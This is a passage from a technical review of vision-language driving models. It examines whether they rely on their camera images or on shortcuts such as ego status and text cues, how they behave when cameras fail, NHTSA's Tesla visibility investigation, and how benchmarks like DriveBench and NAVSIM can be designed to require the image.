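However, bends probably don't explain the whole result. The measured gap between the ends of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths was 1 centimetre. If the model had moved half a metre in each stated direction, the gap should have been about a metre, unless the bends happened to cancel the difference.

The explanation and the path are somewhat connected. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that when noise, fog or a change in brightness altered Alpamayo R1's explanation, the path moved by the equivalent of 2.7 metres at every point, compared with 0.5 metres when the explanation stayed the same word for word. They acknowledge that a common cause earlier in the model could change both, so this doesn't show that the path follows the explanation. Training can make the connection much closer. *Commit2Drive* (2026) tested whether a planner's path followed every decision that the researchers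 imposed on a frame. It did on 99.0% of frames after training with alternative decisions, compared with 32.4% after training only on the expert's decision.

### Which objects move the path?

A model's stated reasons don't reliably show what affects its planned path, so it makes sense to remove objects whether or not the model mentions them. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do They See?* with a method they call Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. They took the busiest suitable frame from each of 210 nuScenes scenes and removed the detected objects one at a time, producing 3,062 edited images. They then compared the paths Alpamayo 1 planned with and without each object.

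The model produces several possible paths for each picture, so the researchers averaged them into one mean path $\bar{p}$. The shift is the average distance between the mean paths over all $T$ points:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\bar{p}_t^{\,\text{removed}} - \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{original}}\right\|.$$

| Removed object | Number | Mean shift (m) | Middle half of shifts (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
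| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.029–0.316 |

Part of this order looks sensible. Traffic lights occupy little of the picture but had more effect on average than cars, many of which were presumably parked or far away. The fire hydrants' place in the order is harder to explain, although there were only 17 of them. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path.

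Random variation probably accounts for some of these oddities. Panda and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, and only 39.7% of the objects ranked in a scene's top three stayed there. Chance would give roughly a quarter at most, but the ranking in any single scene is still unreliable. It is also unclear how much of each shift is noise. Removing an umbrella moved the path by 0.284 metres on average, and removing a car moved it by only 0.06 metres more. Rerunning the original picture with a new seed would show how much the path moves because of the seed alone.

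The object with the largest effect in each scene also tended to be large, covering about 38,700 pixels on average, while objects ranked below fifth covered fewer than 5,000. Removing a large vehicle may have more effect because the vehicle is often more important to a driver, or because more of the picture is repainted. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road or sky would help separate these explanations.

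Panda and colleagues also ran the tests without most of the model's normal input, zeroing every camera except the front one and supplying a single still image. The model may depend on individual objects differently when it has side views and information about motion.

As in the blank-camera results, a larger shift did not mean a larger error. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human one in 49.3% of cases. Among the objects whose removal caused the largest shifts, the size of the shift was almost uncorrelated with the change in error (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). If the model had been using these objects well, removing the important ones should usually have made its paths worse.

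The colour of traffic lights gives the clearest sign that the path depends on what the picture means. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one, as we would expect if the model had been waiting because of the red light. However, the researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. A car at a red light is also usually standing still, so its planned path has almost no length, and any disturbance that makes the model set off will produce a large shift. Removing a different object of the same size from the same red-light scenes would show whether the light itself made the difference.

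## What should a model do when its camera really fails?

A blank-image test measures whether a model uses its camera, not how well it behaves when the camera fails. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. In de Curtò and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and MiniCPM-V-4.5 both chose STOP for every blank picture, so either would presumably try to halt a car whose camera had failed. But with real pictures, only Qwen's choices followed the distance to the car ahead. Unlike MiniCPM, the version of VAD without ego status relied heavily on its cameras, but its collision rate rose sevenfold when Li and colleagues blanked them.

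An all-black picture is the easiest camera failure to catch. An ordinary program can check whether every pixel has the same value, without using the driving model. Glare, fog, dust and dirt are harder to detect because they hide only part of the scene, and there is no obvious point at which the picture becomes useless.

### What a model can do without a picture

Some models invent a scene. Given a black picture, Qwen2-VL-72B wrote that it contained no visible signs of turning or stopping, a description that would also fit a clear view of a car driving straight on. Neither a passenger nor another part of the car's software could detect from that sentence that the camera had failed.

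A planner can also continue the car's previous motion, as Impromptu-VLA did when it kept driving towards a stationary vehicle. This is the right response for a moment. If a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) receives ten pictures a second and loses one, it covers an extra 2.5 metres without new information. After three seconds without pictures, it has covered 75 metres, and something could be in its way.

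Even a model that always stops needs some record of where the road went, because stopping takes time. From the same speed, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about 8 seconds and 104 metres, and hard braking at twice that rate takes about 4 seconds and 52 metres. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that braked in a straight line would end up 11 metres off course after the gentle stop and 2.7 metres off after the hard one.

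Refusing to answer is sensible for a model that answers questions, but a refusal contains no instruction for the steering or the brakes, so another part of the system has to choose one. When de Curtò and colleagues' software couldn't read a model's reply during simulated driving, it carried out SLOW, and they gave the model no credit for that action. On highway-env's default settings, a car told to SLOW still drives at 72 kilometres per hour.

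### When stopping is dangerous

When a vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it should end up in a **minimal risk condition**, which SAE J3016, a widely used set of definitions for driving automation, defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle may reach it by stopping in its lane or by first moving out of traffic. Pulling over is often safer, but the vehicle has to know where the hard shoulder is and whether it is empty, which is difficult if the cameras needed to see this have just failed.

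De Curtò and colleagues' rover experiment shows that a cautious answer can prove little. Gemma 4 gave the rover one instruction every second, and a conventional controller used it to set speed and steering every 0.2 seconds. With blank pictures, the instruction was STOP at all 5,000 steps, and the rover did not reach its goal in any of the 25 runs. If these were the controller's steps, each run lasted 40 seconds and the model gave about 1,000 answers across all runs.

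The rover barely moved, so it must have started at or near a standstill. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a moving vehicle loses its camera. It also gives little evidence that Gemma detected the failure, since the model chose STOP on most steps even with its camera working.

No run ended in a crash, because the controller knew where the obstacles were. In a harder version with 32 runs per condition, the researchers withheld those positions in all but one condition.

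| What guided the rover | Reached the goal | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with obstacle positions | 30 | 2 |
| Controller without obstacle positions | 1 | 31 |
| Gemma 4 choosing only the side to steer to | 0 | 32 |
| The same, with mirrored pictures | 5 | 27 |
| Gemma 4 choosing speed as well | 0 | 11 |

When Gemma could also choose the speed, it chose STOP on 3,970 of 4,554 steps. This prevented many crashes, but in 21 of the 32 runs Gemma neither crashed nor reached the goal.

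A vehicle stopped on a road is an obstacle. A driver approaching at 25 metres per second who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard needs about 90 metres to stop. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, the driver will hit the stopped car at around 19 metres per second (68 kilometres per hour). The same fog could have blinded the stopped car's camera, so stopping in the lane may be most dangerous in the conditions that most often call for it.

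### Knowing about damage and mentioning it

A model can respond suitably only if it treats the picture as unreliable. Xie and colleagues ran two experiments on this with DriveBench's damaged pictures. In one, they mentioned the damage in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day", and measured how accuracy changed on the multiple-choice questions about other vehicles' movements. In the other, they asked the models what kind of damage the picture had.

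The table gives the change in accuracy averaged over all 15 kinds of damage, then for a crashed camera alone. The last two columns show how often each model identified the damage. "Sensor failures" covers crashed cameras, lost frames and saturated pictures.

| Model | Change when told, all damage (points) | Change when told, crashed camera (points) | Identified, all damage | Identified, sensor failures |
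|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −8.0 | −12.9 | 40.4% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | −0.4 | −2.8 | 39.3% | 18.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | +0.6 | −1.3 | 39.3% | 24.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −19.6 | −6.1 | 43.6% | 21.8% |
| InternVL2 8B | −7.1 | −17.5 | 47.8% | 29.9% |
| Phi-3 | −4.5 | +3.0 | 28.2% | 16.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | −9.3 | −16.4 | 36.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −10.3 | −20.9 | 46.0% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | −6.1 | +7.2 | 52.1% | 52.3% |

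Mentioning the damage lowered average accuracy for eight of the nine models, though for LLaVA-1.5 7B the change was tiny. The researchers read the replies and found more expressions of uncertainty, including statements that the object's motion couldn't be determined from the image. The grading counts such replies as wrong, so part of the fall in accuracy comes from models expressing uncertainty instead of guessing from a ruined picture, which is an improvement.

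Xie and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of damage but acknowledge it only when directly prompted. The evidence that they acknowledge it only when prompted is better than the evidence that they are aware of it. A model told that it is snowing may accept the statement whatever the picture looks like. Mentioning snow while showing the model a clear picture would have tested this, but the paper describes no such control. The direct question has a similar weakness, because asking what kind of damage a picture has also reveals that there is some. Still, the better models must have got some information about the type of damage from the picture.

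A model that recognises the damage may still give the same answer about the road. LLaVA-1.5, which always answered "Going Ahead", identified damage about as often as GPT-4o did, but its accuracy hardly changed when the question mentioned the damage.

Across the 12 models, the share of correct identifications ranged from 18.2% for DriveLM-Agent to 52.2% for Oryx. The two models adapted for driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins, scored lowest overall, and each identified only about 9% of sensor failures. Training on driving questions evidently did not teach them to recognise a broken camera, though the unfamiliar type of question may also have lowered their scores.

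Nobody in a moving car will ask the model about its camera, so the software could send it a separate question about picture quality at regular intervals. The model would only need to detect that its view is poor, which is an easier test than naming the exact fault. A model that mistook fog for snow would still pass.

### Repairing, abstaining and using other sensors

Xie and colleagues built a system of this kind. InternVL2 identifies the damage and selects one of several image-restoration programs, each trained on one kind of damage. A separate detector then looks for objects in the restored picture. On nuScenes' detection score, which runs from 0 to 100 here, damage lowered the detector BEVFormer's score from 51.7 to 30.6, and restoration raised it to 35.4. Another detector, DETR3D, fell from 43.4 to 30.8 and rose to 34.1 after restoration. The system thus recovered about a quarter of the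 lost points. The six kinds of damage in this test included fog, darkness and motion blur but no sensor failures, and restoration can't recover a scene that the camera never recorded.

To save computing time, the researchers suggest running the check only when conditions change. That is reasonable for weather, but a camera can fail between one frame and the next, so detecting sudden failures would require another check that uses less computation.

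De Curtò and colleagues took another approach with their hazard monitor, which decides only whether there is a hazard close ahead. Gemma 4-12B and Qwen3.5-9B each judge the original frame and its mirror image, giving four votes, and the monitor raises the alarm if at least two are for a hazard. Mirroring doesn't change the distance to the next car, so if a model's vote changes, its judgement is unreliable.

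The researchers chose this pair of models and the two-vote threshold using 16 frames, then tested the monitor on 272 others.

| Rule | Frames decided | Balanced accuracy | Hazards recognised | Clear frames recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decide | 100% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Abstain on a two-two tie | 82.4% | 97.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Decide only if all four agree | 64.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

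Abstaining on ties raises balanced accuracy but lowers the share of hazards recognised. The published rates imply 212 frames with a hazard and 60 without. When the monitor always decides, it misses 9 hazards and raises 3 false alarms. When it abstains on ties, it avoids the 3 false alarms but also abstains on 45 hazards it had correctly flagged. It still misses the same 9 hazards, because a tie already counted as an alarm and a missed hazard can have at most one vote for a hazard. Requiring unanimity removes 8 of the 9 misses, but something else must then handle more than a third of the frames.

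There has to be a fallback. In the researchers' design, a conventional program handles the tied frames and also controls steering, and the VLMs never choose a lane. The program measures distances from the same picture, which works in a clean simulator but wouldn't help if the camera had failed.

Disagreement between views is also a poor way to detect a dead camera. A uniformly grey picture is identical to its mirror image, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same image will answer both views alike. The monitor would therefore abstain on a blank picture only if its two models disagreed with each other, and they would agree if both defaulted to "clear". The monitor might do better with a partly hidden scene, but its published test used undamaged frames.

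Adding a different kind of sensor avoids some of these problems. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The model produces one path from the cameras, one from the lidar and one from everything together. It treats the path it gave the highest probability as the most reliable, and uses that path as a training target on 32 sample scenes before the test. This method could still favor a bad path because the probability measures the model's confidence. A model with a strong action prior might give a very high probability to going straight on when the camera shows nothing.

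The tests covered darkness, excessive brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur, but not a dead camera. VLM-based planners were more robust than planners without a language model in most of these conditions, but the researchers still judged their robustness inadequate.

They also changed how missing answers affect the score. The usual measure, the average displacement from the human path, leaves out frames where the model gives no valid path, so a model can improve its score by failing on the hardest frames. Their measure divides the error on damaged inputs by the error on clean ones, then multiplies by one plus the share of invalid answers. A model whose error stayed the same but which gave no valid path on 20% of frames would score 1.2, where 1 means no deterioration. This removes the advantage of failing on hard frames, but it penalises a justified refusal as much as a garbled path.

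### The US investigation of Tesla's cameras

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based system used on public roads, handles poor visibility. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it. Because the driver has to take over when the system fails, a timely warning matters more than whether the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

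NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The upgrade covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). An engineering analysis is the last stage before the regulator closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). FSD's "degradation detection system" allegedly fails to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and to warn the driver appropriately.

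NHTSA's findings so far are in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

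Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting during part of the period.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks which conditions the system recognises but drives through, which make it hand over to the driver and which it can't recognise. It also asks how long each step takes, from the first appearance of the obstruction to the alert and then the handover, and whether the car brakes or steers in the meantime. Another request concerns a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's view was impaired or that they needed to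 intervene.

NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and what it gave up to do so. The trade-off is hard because a car checks its cameras so often. A detector that checks ten pictures a second and wrongly reports poor visibility once in 10,000 checks would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Waiting for a full second of consistent reports would prevent most isolated errors, but at 25 metres per second the car would travel another 25 metres before warning the driver.

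The documents don't mention action priors or suggest that FSD defaults to common actions when it can't see. They don't describe the driving model's inner workings either, and it could miss a vehicle in heavy glare simply because the image contains too little information. The documents relate to DriveBench only in that both concern whether a system detects that its image is poor and reports it without being asked.

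The investigation still appears to be open. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those on the nine crashes, the driver alerts and false braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as continuing.

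## Can datasets and training make the image necessary?

Training does little to teach a model to use its camera if the model can get the right output from the wording of a question, the usual answer or the car's own motion. Developers can try to remove these shortcuts from the training data, the test or the planner itself.

### Answer options that reveal the answer

Some driving datasets contain multiple-choice questions written by a language model, and the wording can reveal the correct option. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this at the robotaxi company Zoox in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*. They started with about 60,000 ten-second clips that show traffic from above, not through a car's camera. Each clip is labeled with one road user's action, such as turning, reversing or changing lanes. Gemini 2.5 turned the label into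 a question and a correct answer. It then received both, along with the clip, and wrote three wrong answers.

Without the video, three off-the-shelf models scored between 29.6% and 38.1% on the questions, above the 25% expected from guessing. The correct option came up about equally often in each position, and the researchers found no obvious giveaways, such as differences in length, when they read a sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, which suggests that some of the clues to the answers were habits of Gemini's own writing.

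The problem was much larger after fine-tuning on these questions. The small model Qwen2-VL-2B then scored 93.8% with the video. When the researchers set the video to zeros, it still scored 91.9% on the questions that had no "not visible" option. That is 66.9 points above chance, and more than the 88.7% that human experts averaged on a sample of 360 questions.

Kulgod and colleagues don't identify the exact clues, but the way the answers are produced could create them. The correct answer restates a label, while a separate step invents the wrong ones. A model that trains on tens of thousands of examples could easily learn any consistent difference between the two kinds of sentence and use it to pick the correct answer.

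Their remedy is to reuse correct answers from other clips as the wrong options, instead of writing new ones. For a clip of a turning car, they pick three other labels, such as reversing, stopped and changing lanes. For each label, they take a sentence that was the correct answer for another clip and change only the name of the road user. Every option therefore comes from a correct answer in the dataset, so a model can no longer identify the right one by its style. After training on the new questions, the model scored 27.9% without video, 2.9 points above chance.

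Some of those 2.9 points may not come from wording. Each label other than "not visible" made up between 6.0% and 7.9% of the data. If the wrong options were drawn evenly from the other labels, always choosing the most common of the four manoeuvres offered would score about 27%.

When "not visible" was an option, the blind model apparently chose it nearly every time. Kulgod and colleagues count this as further evidence that the text clues were gone. But a blank video doesn't show the road user, so the answer is reasonable, and choosing it would hide any text clues that remained. The questions without that option are the better test, and the last column of the table uses only those.

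| Answer options | Training | Accuracy with video | Accuracy with video zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini | Standard | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| Borrowed | Standard | 75.7% | 27.9% |
| Borrowed | Curriculum | 77.3% | 30.4% |
| Borrowed | Standard, vision part trained too | 88.1% | 29.5% |
| Borrowed | Curriculum, vision part trained too | 92.1% | 29.9% |

Once the text no longer gave the answers away, accuracy with the video fell by 18 points. The researchers had at first frozen the part of the model that processes images, and training it too recovered most of the loss. That part probably had a lot to learn, because the original training of VLMs includes few traffic scenes from above. Freezing it had done no visible harm while the model could get the answers from the text.

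The curriculum in the table removes the answer options early in training, so that the model has to write the answer itself instead of comparing four sentences. The options then return over the first 670 training steps. With the published settings, the printed formula would never bring them back, so it probably contains a slip. The likely intention is that the share of questions without options at step $t$ is

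$$x(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{t}{670}\right)^2,$$

which is still 75% at the halfway point.

The table doesn't support Kulgod and colleagues' claim that the curriculum makes the model less sensitive to losing the video. Accuracy with the video rose by 1.6 points in one comparison and 4.0 in the other, and accuracy without it also rose slightly. The curriculum may simply have helped the model learn the task. They tested one small model on one task. Borrowing answers works only where each question has a label from a fixed list, so it can't be used for open questions such as what the driver should watch for.

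### A more even spread of answers

Borrowed options don't help if one answer is right most of the time. Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from 200 moments in DriveLM's training set, chosen so that rarer answers came up more often. Among answers about the car's own behaviour, going straight fell from 79% to 56%, and full left and right turns rose from 8% to 17%. The researchers deliberately kept the common actions the most frequent, as they are on real roads.

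This changed how much turns affect the score, but it added no evidence about how models handle them. DriveBench's published counts include only 35 full turns, fewer than the 47 in DriveLM's original validation set, so a score on turns alone is still imprecise.

A more even test also no longer reflects how often situations occur on the road. Suppose model A gets 95% of the straight answers and 40% of the others right, while model B gets 75% of both. With DriveBench's mix of answers, A scores 71% and B scores 75%. With DriveLM's original mix, A scores 83% and B still scores 75%. The first comparison better shows whether a model can recognise a turn, and the second better estimates how often it will be right on an ordinary drive, so an evaluation should report both. If researchers publish the accuracy for each answer, anyone can calculate the overall accuracy for any mix. Figures calculated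 from DriveBench results will be somewhat too high, because Xie and colleagues also removed questions that people found confusing.

Making the dataset more balanced also doesn't remove the information in ego status. Song and colleagues sampled rare situations more heavily for their training data, and their planner still did just as well without images as with them.

### Keeping ego status away from the planner

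The crudest remedy is to withhold the car's speed and past motion. This makes a planner depend on its cameras, but VAD without these inputs seemed to use the cameras mainly to estimate the car's speed, which a speedometer measures more accurately. Estimating speed from images does little to help the planner detect a pedestrian.

In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) keep ego status but limit where it enters the planner. They argue that planners like VAD mix it into the visual features too early, which lets the planning module bypass the scene. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that represents the surroundings without ego status and another that uses ego status in the usual way. A final module combines the two branches' outputs to produce the path.

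They tested the design by giving false speeds to AdaptiveAD and to a copy of VAD that they had trained themselves. The first two columns of figures give the displacement error from the human path on nuScenes, and the last two give the driving score, out of 100, in the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive.

| Reported speed | VAD, error (m) | AdaptiveAD, error (m) | VAD, driving score | AdaptiveAD, driving score |
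|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 | 0.47 | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Half | 3.05 | 2.41 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Zero | 5.54 | 4.08 | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 | 5.06 | 6.1 | 9.4 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveAD relies much less on ego status. Its errors are lower than the other planner's throughout, but they were also lower to begin with. With the speed set to zero, both planners' errors grew roughly ninefold, and both lost about 30 points in Bench2Drive. On nuScenes, the planners differ most clearly when the speed is set to 100 metres per second, which ordinary software could reject as impossible.

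Separating the branches alone raised the error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, although collisions fell from 0.22% to 0.15%. Adding two training tasks and starting the final module from a summary of the scene then reduced the error to 0.47 metres. The main results include no run with blank cameras. A planner that depends less on its speed reading may depend more on the picture or may follow its default path, and tests with false speeds can't distinguish the two.

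Another option is to train the vision part on something that ego status doesn't contain. In *TerraTransfer++*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a driving policy without images, in a simulator where the same policy controlled every vehicle. They then trained a planner to reproduce, from camera images, the internal features that represent the road and the other vehicles. Speed and steering alone can't supply those features, so the vision part has to get them from the image. This is a good reason to expect the planner to use its cameras, but the researchers don't report testing it with the cameras blanked.

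### Scenes that extrapolation doesn't solve

A test can also leave out the scenes where continuing the current motion is good enough. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of this kind, built from nuPlan's recordings. The planner receives real sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

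$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12},$$

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress along the route, TTC for keeping a safe time gap to a possible collision, and C for comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the results usually appear as percentages.

The researchers chose scenes by running a planner that keeps its speed and heading constant and removing every scene where it scored above 80%. They also removed scenes where the human driver scored below 80%, many of which had faulty labels. This filtering lowered the constant planner's average from 79% to 22% and raised the human score from 91% to 95%. The navigation command comes from the lane map, so it doesn't reveal the human driver's path as the nuScenes command did.

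NAVSIM also publishes a blind baseline, a small network that receives only speed, acceleration and the command. It scored 65.6 in the original paper, where the best planners with sensors scored 84.0. On the later leaderboard, it averages 66.4 over three training runs. The leading camera-based planner is now Xiong and colleagues' TerraTransfer++, at 95.5, so the gap has grown from about 18 points to 29. On the hard test set of NAVSIM's second version, which adds artificial views from shifted positions and traffic that reacts, TerraTransfer++ scores 59.4 and the blind network scores 14.2.

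TerraTransfer++ scores above the human driver, who gets 94.8. NAVSIM measures progress against a rule-based planner, and the human drivers lose points for going more slowly than that planner would, so the higher score doesn't mean that TerraTransfer++ drives better than people do.

The gap also exists partly because developers have spent two years improving planners with cameras and have put much less effort into blind ones. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed the camera input from DrivoR, a strong recent planner, and its planning network scored 72.9 on ego status alone.

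They then replaced the current pictures with stored visual features from earlier drives. For each test scene, their planner retrieves features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features can show where the road bends and whether traffic there is usually dense, but not which vehicles are there now or whether the light is red. In a separate experiment, they supplied a detailed map instead.

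| Planner | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| Small ego-status network | 66.4 | 14.2 |
| DrivoR without cameras | 72.9 | 28.3 |
| DrivoR with a map instead | 86.6 | 40.8 |
| DrivoR with memories instead | 91.1 | 45.0 |
| DrivoR with cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 |
| TerraTransfer++ | 95.5 | 59.4 |

Without its cameras, DrivoR loses 20.8 points on the first version and 18.4 on the second. Memories recover 18.2 and 16.7 of those points, respectively. So most of what the cameras add to this planner's score is information about the road, which doesn't change from one drive to the next.

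Löwens and colleagues found two reasons why the planner could do so well without seeing the traffic. The filter removes scenes that can be solved by driving at constant speed, but it keeps scenes in which the driver has already begun to brake, and the recorded speed and acceleration show the braking. The planner with memories also drove more cautiously, and the score barely penalises caution. A path with perfect marks except for 60% progress gets 10/12, or 83%, and even a car that made no progress could get 58%.

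The planner did much worse without cameras in tests where it had to react. Bench2Drive's routes start with the car standing still, so its initial motion reveals nothing, and they last far longer than four seconds. DrivoR completed 30.5% of them successfully with cameras, 9.5% with memories and 2.4% with neither. On a small set of 21 safety tests in RealEngine, another simulator, with extra vehicles inserted into the scene, it scored 53.8 with cameras, 28.1 with memories and 39.2 with neither.

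A long drive doesn't by itself make the image necessary. In the nuScenes part of HUGSIM, where drives lasted up to 56 seconds, memories scored 32.2 and cameras 36.4, perhaps because most of the routes are straight. Difficult traffic doesn't guarantee a useful test either, because in some of HUGSIM's hardest scenarios other vehicles hit the car whatever it does. Xiong and colleagues report that accelerating straight ahead scores 0.227 out of 1 at the hardest level, more than any planner that reacts.

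### A blind baseline can reveal a broken score

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, tested a blind planner that always drives straight and receives no information about other road users. Under one documented software setup for NAVSIM 2.2, it scored 79.6, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0.

The cause was a numerical fault in the step that estimates speeds from a path, which sent simulated cars kilometres off the road. NAVSIM does not penalise a planner for failing certain checks if the human driver failed them too. The fault also affected the human paths, so nearly all failures went unpenalised. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty step, the blind planner scored 13.3 and the human replay 88.9.

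The fault depends on the versions of the supporting software, so it doesn't invalidate NAVSIM scores in general. One published score of 41.7 on the hard set came out at 41.74 under a different setup and 0.0 under the faulty one. But without a blind planner to compare against, a developer might have thought the human driving score of 74.0 was normal.

### The same text with different pictures

Song and colleagues propose a remedy that would let the planner keep its ego status. An extra training stage would give the model identical text with different pictures, each requiring a different output.

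Suppose the text gives a speed of 10 metres per second. In one picture the road is clear, and the car should be 30 metres ahead after three seconds. In the other there is a queue, and the car should stop after 12 metres. A model that ignores the picture predicts the same position $b$ both times. If the correct positions are $y_1$ and $y_2$, its average error is

$$\frac{\|b-y_1\| + \|b-y_2\|}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{\|y_1-y_2\|}{2},$$

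or at least 9 metres, however well it uses the text. Only the picture can reduce the error further. Reinforcement learning on ordinary recordings gave their models no such incentive, since extrapolating the car's motion already earned most of the reward.

They also suggest pairing a picture with the ego status and history from another scene. If the other scene's path would be unsafe in the pictured scene, training would penalise the model for planning anything close to it. This would teach the model what to avoid but not what to do instead, so training would also need examples with correct paths.

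Song and colleagues left both ideas for future work, and there appears to be no published test that gives driving planners identical text with different pictures. Goyal and colleagues applied the same principle to visual question answering by collecting pairs of similar photographs that give different answers to the same question. *Commit2Drive* did the reverse for driving. It kept the frame the same and varied the decision, and the planned path then followed the imposed decision far more reliably. Varying the picture might work equally well, but that remains to be shown.

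The pairs would be hard to find because two recorded moments rarely have the same speed, history and command but different correct paths. A driver who has seen a queue, for instance, has usually begun to slow down. Editing a car into or out of a picture avoids this problem, but the recorded human path may no longer be correct, so someone has to work out a new one. The edit may also leave traces that a model could learn to brake for instead of the car.

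### What a low blind score leaves open

If no blind model can do well on a test, a high score requires information from the image. Researchers can try only some blind models, so the evidence is only as good as the strongest one they try. Without video, an off-the-shelf Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 4.6 points above chance on the Zoox questions. That result alone would suggest that the questions contain almost no text clues, but training a smaller model on them showed that they contain more.

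Even a blind score far below those of sighted models doesn't show which part of the image a sighted model uses. NAVSIM's blind network is far behind the leading planners, yet earlier pictures of the same road closed most of DrivoR's gap. Those pictures contain visual information, but they don't show whether a car ahead is braking now.

The same can happen with cues in the current picture. Suppose a planner has learned to stop at red lights from the brake lights of the car in front. It would do badly with a blank picture and very well with real ones, as long as there was a car in front. If it were first in the queue, it would drive through the red light. A test could expose this only with frames that contain one cue without the other, such as a red light with no car ahead, or a car braking under a green one.
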